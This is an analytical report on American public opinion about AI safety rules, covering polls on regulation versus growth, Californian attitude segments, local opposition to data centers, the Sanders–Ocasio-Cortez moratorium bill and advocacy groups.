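The change in opinions didn't last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the four groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. Reading one short text is different from hearing a campaign repeat its message for months, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of campaigning.

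Other studies also support the idea that persuading people is different from mobilizing them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system tried to persuade people. Its effects on their attitudes had no detectable correlation with its effects on their behavior. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while behavior changed mostly among those who already did. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) found that the importance people gave climate change predicted their support and political action only weakly compared with their beliefs and policy preferences. If the same is true of AI, even a perfect measure of how important the issue is to people would poorly predict who will act.

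The content of the message may also matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe had the least. This is compatible with the three-country experiment, which compared messages about jobs with no message at all, because jobs could be the best theme and still not get more people to sign a petition.

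### How well the election fits the experiment

The election fits only part of Battiston and colleagues' account. They argued that parties had little reason to build campaigns around AI, because voters held moderate views and political messages moved them closer together. Two years later, Democratic candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centers central to their campaigns, according to CBS News, and both won. The 66 to 31 split among voters who called the issue crucial also suggests the issue had begun to divide voters along party lines.

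But these candidates were talking about data centers, while the fictional politician in the experiment was describing the future of the job market. People who live in a town with a planned data center know what they stand to lose, whereas even economists can't predict the future of the job market. Battiston and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about who will win and lose from AI makes politicians cautious, and opposition to data centers may have spread partly because it comes without that uncertainty. Rules for testing frontier models are much more like the job market in this respect, since few voters can say how such rules would affect them.

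The exit poll can't show whether political messages about AI discourage people from voting, because it covers only people who voted. Testing that would require turnout records from similar districts, some where candidates campaigned on AI and some where they didn't.

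## Do voters who want growth from AI count as supporters of safety rules?

Growth-focused voters put economic growth, innovation or national competitiveness first when they judge AI policy. Some people in the AI debate see them as natural supporters of safety rules, because anyone who wants companies to build AI has reason to fear that an accident or public anger would halt development. Others expect these voters to stop supporting the rules once the rules slow growth or threaten the American lead over China.

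The size of the majority for safety rules depends partly on whether voters who want growth from AI count as supporters. In Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, a 2025 survey, 70% of Californians wanted strong laws on AI, and about a third of those people belonged to the two groups most excited about the technology.

### When the question names a cost

The most lopsided result comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP is a nonprofit that works on US competitiveness in AI, so it had no obvious interest in making fast development look unpopular. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI capabilities to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.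 Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

The wording probably increased support for the rules. "Maintain" suggests that such rules already exist and that faster development would mean giving them up, although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Mentioning data security may also have attracted people who mainly want companies to protect their personal information.

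In March 2025, 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", according to *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* by the polling firm Change Research. Another 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose the strict rules.

In March 2026, Napolitan News Service asked whether limited or strict regulation of AI was the bigger risk, noting that strict regulations might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% of respondents and strict regulation for 33%, so the stricter option won narrowly.

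Two Fox News polls presented voters with a competing goal rather than a drawback. In December 2025, voters chose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, they chose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

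| Poll | What the cautious option might cost, or its rival would promote | Sided with caution or rules | Sided with speed or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | China might become the world leader | 43% | 33% |
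| Fox News, May 2026 | Innovation | 80% | 19% |

The share siding with growth rises from 9% when the downside is slower development to 33% when it is China leading in AI. This gives some support to the view that growth-focused voters are unreliable supporters of safety rules. But the questions differ in other ways, and Napolitan asked people to compare risks, not to choose a policy.

A Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 tests the China argument better. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, but Swartz calls them a majority only when describing the firm's March 2025 survey. Republican support may have weakened over the year, or losing to China may be harder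 to accept than slower innovation.

Growth-focused voters also seem to be younger than average. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

### People who want the lead and the rules

The dispute is over voters who care a lot about growth or American leadership and still choose safety rules. Vigers and Lall don't say how many of Gallup's respondents did both, but their totals set a minimum. 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% chose the rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 79 + 80 − 100 = 59% of adults did both.

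At least 75% of people who valued American leadership (59 of every 79) also chose rules that might slow development. At most 11% (9 of every 79) chose speed, and the share is that high only if everyone who chose speed also valued American leadership.

Change Research's March 2025 survey gives a looser lower bound. In it, 65% of voters considered preserving the US lead over China a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. By the same arithmetic, at least 27% of all voters, or 42% of those who wanted to preserve the lead, wanted both the lead and strict rules. More than half of Republicans chose strict rules, so more than 30% of Republicans must have wanted both.

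Adults who trusted AI were also almost as likely to choose the rules as adults overall. Vigers and Lall report that 31% of adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. Of the 80% of adults who chose the rules, 30% trusted AI this much, which is 24% of all adults. So about 77% of the people who trusted AI (24 of every 31) chose the rules.

These calculations use a broad definition of growth-focused voters. People can easily say that American leadership is important without putting it first. A stricter definition would count only people who chose speed over rules, but those voters would oppose the rules by definition, so their support couldn't be tested. Settling the dispute requires a way to identify growth-focused voters that doesn't depend on their answer about regulation.

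The number of voters who want growth from AI may be falling. In February 2026, Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters, and 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. More expected the change to be negative (43%) than positive (25%), as Swartz notes. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 interviews in June 2026, found that optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs had declined over the previous year.

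### Sorting people by their attitudes

Segmentation, which sorts respondents by their pattern of answers, is another way to find growth-focused voters. Diffusion used it in California with the TechEquity Collaborative and two research firms. They surveyed 1,400 adults between April 29 and May 8, 2025, including extra Black, Asian American and technology-savvy respondents, then weighted the results to match the state's adult population.

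The researchers first chose the most informative questions about values, worldviews, perceived risks and emotional reactions to AI. They did this with factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They then grouped people using k-means clustering, which treats each person's answers as a point in space and places a set number of centers among the points. A computer assigns each person to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

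The method always produces groups, even if there are no natural gaps between people's attitudes. Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. Diffusion tried four, five and six, and chose five partly because those groups were easiest to interpret. It looked for profiles such as "base support" and "strong opposition", so it is less surprising that it found similar ones.

A group's name can hide a lot about its members. The label "Cautiously Disengaged", for example, fits two conflicting descriptions of the same people. According to Diffusion's report, they have the lowest civic engagement of any group, but Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, describes them as civically engaged in general but disengaged on AI.

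| Group | Share of adults | Excited about AI's future | Concerned | Want strong laws | Trust companies instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% | 18% | 48% | 37% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% | Not given | 70% | 24% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 12% | 75% | 81% | 9% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 2% | 96% | 82% | 6% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | Not given | 63% | 69% | 17% |

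A national typology would be more useful, but the best-known new one doesn't cover AI. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,357 US adults into nine groups for Pew Research Center, using 30 questions on subjects such as religion, immigration and business regulation. They warn that analysts' decisions can change such groupings dramatically and that even the order in which respondents are sorted can matter, although the versions they tried shared many features.

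The group that Kiley and colleagues call the Pragmatic and Polite Right might include growth-focused supporters of safety rules, but this is a guess about its members' views on AI. They are conservative on economic issues, and 78% prefer gradual solutions to quick ones that might make problems worse. Pew could check this guess because it can link panel members' answers across surveys, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked members of the same panel in June how important it was for the US to lead in AI.

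### How the coalition grows and shrinks

Campaigners can make the Californian coalition look very large or very small by choosing which groups to include. The last column below shows the sum of each group's size multiplied by its support for strong laws.

| Groups counted | Share of adults in them | Share of all adults who are in them and want strong laws |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 16% |
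| Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists | 33% | 27% |
| Skeptics, Populists and Cautiously Disengaged | 63% | 48% |
| Everyone except Market Optimists | 86% | 64% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% |

Leaving out Market Optimists shrinks the coalition by about 7 points. Leaving out Hopeful Regulators as well removes another 16 and brings it to just below half of adults. Hopeful Regulators are also the group most likely to be registered to vote, at 93%, so the loss from excluding them would probably be even larger in an election.

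Excluding Hopeful Regulators would also be strange, because they are the only group in which large majorities are excited about AI and want strong laws. Support for those laws is higher among Alarmed Populists, but some of them might prefer to stop AI altogether. The question offered only strong laws or trusting companies to innovate responsibly, so the answers don't distinguish people who want AI regulated from people who want it stopped. A definition that included Alarmed Populists but not Hopeful Regulators would describe opposition to AI better than support for building it safely.

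Market Optimists are harder to classify. Diffusion describes them as locked into an anti-regulation position, yet the share who want strong laws is 11 points larger than the share who trust companies. The survey included only about 200 of them, so chance could account for that gap. The safest reading is that this group, the most growth-focused in California, is too divided to count as either natural backers or opponents of safety rules.

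None of the groups had to give anything up in this question, so it doesn't show whether their support would last. Diffusion did measure how convincing people found an industry argument against regulation. Hopeful Regulators averaged 75%, Alarmed Populists 72% and the Cautiously Disengaged 63%. If finding that argument convincing makes a supporter unreliable, then Alarmed Populists, the most frightened group, are almost as unreliable as Hopeful Regulators.

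Support for several rules rose during the survey, even among Market Optimists, whose net support for privacy protections went up by 8 points. But respondents had heard messages that Diffusion and its partners designed to build support. The rules also covered privacy, civil rights and discrimination, and people might react differently to a rule that delayed a new model.

### China and the Californian groups

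The China argument moved two of the Californian groups in opposite directions, which neither side of the dispute would predict. Diffusion asked how important it was for America to advance AI, with and without the words "before China does". Adding those words raised net importance from +20 to +35 across the sample and from −39 to +2 among Alarmed Populists, but lowered it from +77 to +44 among Market Optimists.

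Diffusion suggests that Market Optimists care about personal gain and markets, and that talk of a national race sounds to them like government interference. Other explanations are possible, and the size of the fall is uncertain. If half of the group saw each wording, only about 100 Market Optimists answered each version, and chance could produce a difference of around 20 points. The observed fall is larger than that, but comparing five groups on many questions will produce some large differences by chance.

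If the result holds up, the term "growth-focused" may combine two different groups of voters, those who want AI for its economic benefits and those who want to beat China. A campaign that invoked China to oppose safety rules could then work better on people who fear AI than on those who are excited about it. Stone writes that Alarmed Populists see China as confirming their fear of powerful outside forces, while Pragmatic Skeptics see talk of China as a corporate smokescreen.

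But someone could want America to advance AI before China does and also want every advanced model tested, as many of Change Research's respondents apparently did. So the question doesn't show that competing with China makes anyone want weaker rules.

### The pro-technology case for safety rules

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in his spring 2026 essay *Failing the Future* that people who want rapid AI progress need safety rules for their own reasons. He says accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with few restrictions, have been stalling by fighting state laws and trying to preempt them without offering federal rules to replace them.

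He thinks stalling will fail because AI will eventually face comprehensive regulation. Accelerationists who deny there is a problem can't propose their own solutions to it, so other people will write the rules. The least careful companies can also cause harms that turn the public against the whole industry. Those harms are visible and politicians can exploit them, while voters have trouble connecting AI with its benefits.

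Leicht expects populists in both parties to attack AI in the 2028 presidential primaries. He asks what a moderate should say in a debate when an opponent calls for a pause to protect American lives and jobs, and admits that he doesn't know. But he argues that a moderate who has helped pass a serious law would at least have a record to defend, while one who has only opposed regulation would have to abandon the industry or risk losing.

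Leicht therefore wants accelerationists to help pass a broader law in 2027 than the narrowest one they could get. He expects it to need at least third-party oversight and an active labor policy, meaning government help for workers who lose or have to change jobs. He also wants donors to fund moderates who support such a law instead of attacking politicians who favor some regulation.

This is a stronger argument about politicians and donors than about voters. Leicht doesn't claim that growth-focused voters already want safety rules, and he concedes that a moderate position will never win as many votes as an anti-AI one. If he is right, pro-technology politicians should support some safety rules even when their voters are indifferent.

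The weakest step in the argument is the claim that safety rules would reduce public anger. Opponents of data centers mostly have local complaints that a law on testing frontier models would not address. Leicht partly anticipates this by asking for labor policy as well. But a law that addresses more of the public's complaints is likely to cost the industry more, which gives accelerationists less reason to support it.

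The safety policy he recommends is also fairly light. He sees promise in OpenAI's Industrial Policy Blueprint, which combines minimal guardrails with measures to help society adapt, and he calls that approach accelerationist because it aims to create conditions for maximum speed. Mandatory third-party oversight would still count as a binding rule, but a plan that only helped society adapt to whatever companies released would not.

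### Reasons to distrust the alliance

Accelerationists could answer that stalling is working. By Leicht's own account, it had produced a draw, with no ban on state AI laws but no substantive federal regulation either. He describes the industry's side moving from a broad moratorium on state laws to narrower requests and then to a proposed national framework. He takes this as evidence that the strategy is failing, but an accelerationist could conclude that every concession leads to another demand.

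Democrats who favor "abundance", the idea that government should remove obstacles to building things people need, might accept Leicht's goal but worry about the method. Permits and reviews that began as protections have delayed housing and power lines, and an AI review board could cause delays too. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every advanced model, but a much weaker one to requiring that test results be published.

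Some safety advocates think the other side's obstruction is deliberate. Leicht acknowledges that many of his readers would happily let the accelerationists fail and deal with whoever came next. In *A Coalition For The Future*, an earlier essay about an AI conference called The Curve, he describes a proposed "grand bargain" in which safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models and accelerationists would get broad preemption of state laws. He says that few people he spoke to would have refused the deal, but that each side doubted it could trust the other.

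Both sides soon had more reasons for doubt. Leicht writes that a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence confirmed many observers' fears about the safety movement. Angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, made others doubt that accelerationists wanted a compromise.

Safety advocates have a particular reason to hesitate over this bargain, because preemption and the federal safety rules would not take effect together. Preemption could stop states from enforcing their laws as soon as Congress passed it. The federal rules might need an agency to write detailed standards, hire staff and take companies to court, and a later administration could neglect this work. Delaying preemption until the rules were in force would reduce this risk, but accelerationists would then have to trust Congress to deliver preemption later.

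### What each side means by a backer

People who favor the alliance count anyone who chooses safety rules today as a supporter, including when a pollster mentions a cost. By that definition, at least 75% of voters who value American leadership in AI are supporters, according to Gallup. Even California's Market Optimists lean slightly toward strong laws.

Skeptics question who would still support safety rules if the rules required real sacrifices. They have some evidence. In POLITICO's poll, MAGA voters split evenly between making AI safe and beating China. The majority for rules also tends to shrink when the stated sacrifice is larger. But nobody in these polls had yet given up anything for the rules.

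This standard is reasonable, but it would disqualify many other supporters too. Alarmed Populists might leave to join a campaign to ban AI, and the Cautiously Disengaged have weak convictions and might leave for almost any reason. Applying the standard only to growth-focused voters would make them look less reliable than other supporters, whether or not they are.

It makes more sense to count supporters separately for each rule. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% of Republican voters said the government should be able to delay the release of an AI system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Only 8% said it should not. ARI campaigns for AI rules, and its question mentioned no drawbacks. Still, people who want growth from AI are unlikely to worry about a power that the government would use only against dangerous systems,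 leaving the rest unaffected.

Requiring approval for every advanced model would conflict more with what these voters want, because it would delay safe products too. A growth-focused voter could consistently support the FRONTIER Act, which would allow release by default, and oppose the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would not. A poll that asked only whether she supported "AI safety rules" would not show that she favored one bill and opposed the other.

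## Do opponents of data centers and of large technology companies count as supporters?

Many Americans who oppose data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, also want more regulation of AI. But few of them give AI safety as their reason. Some campaigners think the reason doesn't matter, because anything that slows construction also slows dangerous AI. Others expect these opponents to accept a deal that offers lower electricity bills or guaranteed jobs but no safety rules.

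### How residents stop a data center

On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. The commission normally had about three visitors, so it had to move the meeting to a larger space. Developers wanted a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred people spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m., according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In November the township halted data center development for six months, and the developers later withdrew the project.

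Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and one feared that the complex would destroy the area's rural nature. Dan Bonello, who organized against the project, described a crowd that ranged from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. They all wanted the commission to refuse the exemption, so they didn't have to agree about AI.

Water is also the most common complaint in press accounts of other local fights. Understanding AI considers this complaint weak because data centers use little water compared with factories or farms. Complaints about electricity have more substance, since data centers use a great deal of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new infrastructure on to all their customers. Mother Jones reports that residents also object to noisy cooling systems, smoke from on-site gas turbines and the small number of jobs.

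Local governments can refuse zoning changes or temporarily halt construction. By August 2026, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers, according to figures from the climate news outlet Heatmap cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Some disputes end in court, as in Virginia, where a county board gave up its years-long legal defense of zoning changes for a project of up to 37 buildings near the Manassas battlefield, The Spokesman-Review reported.

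Officials in several states have also moved to pause data centers. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities, and the governor of Texas froze several projects pending an audit. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month halt, but the governor vetoed it, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a data center at a closed mill in the town of Jay (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*).

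It's hard to say how much construction these campaigns have stopped. By October 2026, developers had canceled projects worth more than $260 billion that year, according to Heatmap's figures in Mother Jones, but they also cancel projects for other reasons. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), a University of Virginia project, gives a lower estimate, that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion.

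### How many people oppose data centers?

In early September 2026, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported building data centers for AI in the United States. They opposed it by 61% to 34%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Among those who had voted for Trump in 2024, 49% were in favor and 47% opposed.

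Most other polls ask about data centers near the respondent's home. They include a Gallup survey described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*, a June poll by Reuters (2026) and the research firm Ipsos, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Where the data center would be | Opposed | In favor |
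|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | Respondent's area | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March | Respondent's area | 71% | Just over 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June | Respondent's community | 57% | 14% |
| Annenberg | June–July | Respondent's area | 61% | 14% |
| New York Times/Siena | September | Anywhere in the US | 61% | 34% |

Gallup and Annenberg asked at about the same time in the spring, but their results differ by 22 points. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which 30% of respondents chose, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Without the neutral answers, opposition in Annenberg's survey rises from 49% to 70%, almost the same as in Gallup's. So opposition figures above 70% probably include many people without a firm view.

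Opposition to data centers has grown, though. In Heatmap's polls, the share who would oppose one nearby rose from 42% in September 2025 to 71% in May 2026 (News Ghana, *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*), and then to 75% in August. Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that the issue also became more partisan in the first half of 2026.

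Some people who oppose data centers don't want to stop them everywhere. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 56% of voters favored limits on AI data centers, while 38% favored a total ban on further construction.

### Do the same people want safety rules?

In June and July 2026, Annenberg asked the same people about local data centers and AI regulation. 61% opposed local data centers, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least 29% of adults (61 + 68 − 100) therefore held both views, which is nearly half of those who opposed data centers.

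If opposing data centers and wanting more regulation were unrelated, 68% of the opponents would want more regulation, the same as everyone else. Annenberg's release doesn't give the actual share, which could be between 48% and 100%. The CNN Voter Poll can't be used to estimate it, because it combined AI and data centers in one item.

Opposition to data centers and demand for AI regulation seem partly separate. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to data centers surged while demand for regulation hardly changed, so most people who turned against data centers must have either wanted regulation already or still not wanted it. Heavy users of AI were less pessimistic about it than non-users but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% vs. 64%).

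Other researchers have found a closer connection between opposition to data centers and views of AI. The polling firm Public First (2026) found that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. The National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The institute concluded that people judged data centers as part of the AI industry, but judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons.

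This seems to conflict with the reasons people give. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 32% cited water or the environment as their biggest concern, and 21% cited the impact on local communities and resources. Only 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% cited concerns about AI regulation. But people may name a concrete problem when their real objection is to the industry. The LessWrong forum essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* makes this argument and lists AI, large technology companies and big money among the things people distrust.

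People can distrust the industry without supporting safety rules. Someone who thinks Meta has too much power might want the government to tax it heavily or break it up, but neither would make Meta test its models for dangerous abilities. Opponents of large technology companies should count as supporters of AI development under safety constraints only if they also say they want binding safety rules.

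### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to combine these causes in one bill, six months before Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already underway, but would let existing data centers keep running.

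The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if their equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that ordinary business and cloud data centers can have these features too, so the halt would reach far beyond frontier AI.

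The halt would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviewed and approved AI products before their release, checking among other things that they did not threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers benefited from AI, through policies that prevented job displacement and shared AI companies' wealth with the public
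- new data centers did not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities could approve or reject new data centers, which would have to create union jobs and could not receive subsidies.

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

Federal approval before release is a binding safety rule, so someone who supports the whole bill supports safety-constrained development, at least on paper. But the other conditions could keep the halt in place long after Congress had set up a safety review, since no country knows how to prevent all job losses from a new technology. A later Congress could also change the law and lift the halt after dealing only with electricity bills.

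More than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental group Food and Water Watch, had already called for a federal moratorium on data centers in December 2025, citing electricity bills among other concerns, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 with nine cosponsors. The bill summary in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products could threaten. Ocasio-Cortez's office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The new phrase is less about catastrophe, though this may be only a change of tone,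 since she still spoke of "existential harm".

Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Democratic Senator Mark Warner called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would help China (Deseret News, *Lawmakers want to ban AI data centers*, 2026). In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Omaar (2026) argued that none of the sponsors' worries about existential risk, household costs and jobs justifies halting construction.

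AI safety advocates disagree about the bill. Organizers of a protest in San Francisco that March, which called for a pause in AI development, were excited to have Sanders on their side. But *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* (2026), an essay by a writer who shares his fear of superintelligence, warns that the bill would tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing politics. The writer instead wants an international treaty banning superintelligence, enforced by monitoring data centers.

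Asterisk points out that a statement Sanders made in February put the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and AI safety last. A reader replied that the bill opens with quotations about job loss and existential risk. Both observations are correct. Sanders made the February statement in response to a local moratorium in Denver, so he may emphasize whichever problem his audience is already discussing.

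### Why populists took up AI

Populists present politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful elite, and AI fits this story well. Sanders objects to "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" making decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said in February 2026 that losing access to paying jobs topped his list of AI risks. He has also stressed child safety and electricity bills. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has attacked AI as a threat to working people, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

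In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that Democrats have more to gain from attacking AI than Republicans do. Democrats who already campaign against large corporations can extend those campaigns to AI companies. Republicans depend on an alliance with technology investors, and their president has publicly supported the AI boom. Leicht also warns safety advocates not to assume that anger about jobs will produce support for strong AI regulation, because parties may find other ways to win votes on jobs.

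Testing frontier models wouldn't address most of these grievances. A model could pass every test of whether it helps people make biological weapons and still replace thousands of workers. A job guarantee would help those workers but wouldn't require anyone to test the model.

Still, some populists have proposed safety rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Sanders's moratorium bill both call for federal approval before release, one of the strictest forms of safety-constrained development. Bannon's attacks on AI don't show which rules he would accept. Groups focused on jobs can support safety rules, as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did when it endorsed California's SB 1047.

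These alliances can be uncomfortable for both sides. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk had alienated some people on the labor left. Some critics of AI companies dismiss such warnings as industry hype. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears AI could threaten humanity's existence, went to a protest in Britain in February 2026 organized by the campaign group Pause AI and a left-leaning group. He disliked most of the speeches and complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

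### Does blocking construction slow dangerous AI?

Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, so companies that can't build data centers may have to develop AI more slowly. If so, a resident who opposes a data center only to keep their street quiet helps delay dangerous AI as much as one who opposes it out of fear of superintelligence.

Local campaigns may not reduce total construction very much. Understanding AI reports that a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one in a county about a hundred miles away. Companies can also build abroad. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, consider aging power grids and connection delays a far greater risk to the data center boom than community opposition. If electricity is the main limit, canceling one project may free up power for another.

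A national halt would be harder to avoid, but the LessWrong critic of Sanders's bill expects even a full year of it to delay frontier AI by only months. The critic gives no calculation for this estimate. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies could spend more on getting better results from them. A delay also makes AI safer only if researchers and governments use the time well, and a commenter on the essay warned that more dangerous systems could appear quickly once companies got more computing power.

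Blocking data centers might slow dangerous AI, but that wouldn't make the people blocking them supporters of safety rules. A shortage of electrical equipment would slow AI too, and it wouldn't be evidence of what the public wants. Any slowdown from blocking data centers would still give safety campaigners a reason to work with the opponents. Researchers could test how strong that reason is by checking whether companies that lost sites had less computing power a year or two later than they had planned, or got the same amount elsewhere.

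### Would opponents settle for lower bills?

Politicians and companies are already offering settlements that leave out AI safety. In March 2026, the White House brought technology leaders to Washington to pledge that they would pay for their data centers' electricity (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By June, members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen data center bills in three months, several of them to protect consumers from higher energy costs, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

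Concessions from companies might reduce opposition to data centers. A 2025 Navigator Research survey, reported by Moneywise, found that people preferred protecting consumers from environmental harm and higher costs over halting construction. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to roughly halve a 40,000-acre project and return excess water to the Great Salt Lake after local politicians and residents objected. Leicht told ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, that companies could probably buy off local resistance by letting towns compete for payments, though few towns have the power connections that companies want.

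However, opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from 51% in February to 71% in May, even though technology leaders made their electricity pledge in between. Perhaps people didn't believe the pledge, and a law would persuade more of them. Payments to nearby residents would also miss most opponents. In a poll Axios reported in June, only 8% of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Leicht doubts that companies can buy off state and federal resistance as easily as local resistance, because the argument at those levels is also about money and power.

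A settlement therefore looks likely in some towns but harder to reach nationally. If national opponents hold out for more, they could demand taxes or job guarantees instead of safety tests. But a settlement wouldn't necessarily reduce public support for safety rules. Demand for AI regulation didn't rise along with opposition to data centers, so it might not fall if that opposition faded. Safety campaigners would mainly lose potential allies who are willing to stay late into the night at planning meetings.

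To find out what opponents would accept, researchers could describe a nearby data center and randomly vary whether the company guaranteed stable electricity bills, paid the town, or had to pass federal safety tests on its AI models. If the tests made people more willing to accept the data center even when stable bills were guaranteed, AI safety would be part of what they wanted. The AI Policy Institute came close to this experiment when it let voters choose between no data center and one with AI guardrails, but it didn't compare the guardrails with a promise on bills.

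Researchers could also follow groups like the one in Howell after they win and count how many members later contact legislators about AI. Annenberg may not need a new survey, because most of its respondents answered its questions about data centers and regulation twice. It could check how many opponents of data centers want more regulation, and whether the people who turned against data centers also changed their minds about regulation.

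## Which organizations campaign for and against binding rules, and what do they want?

The two richest groups campaigning on AI rules in the United States both want companies to keep building AI, and both get much of their money from the technology industry. Public First backs candidates who favor stricter oversight, and by its own count it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state ones and spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many smaller groups also campaign, over concerns ranging from children's chatbots to human extinction.

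| Group | Position | What it wants | Who pays for or backs it | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First and Public First Action | For binding rules | Disclosure by frontier developers, a strong federal law, and no preemption without one | Anthropic, AI company employees, undisclosed donors | Ads and three super PACs |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | For binding rules | Federal rules that depend on how risky a system is | Foundations and individuals, no companies | Policy advocacy and polls |
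| Guardrails Alliance | For binding rules | Safety rules, workers' rights, less political power for AI billionaires | Tech workers and unions | A super PAC |
| Tomorrow Together | For binding rules | New limits on AI and data centers | Democratic strategists | Election spending and message research |
| Unions | For binding rules | Protection of jobs and pay, sometimes safety rules too | Their members | Endorsing bills, backing campaigns |
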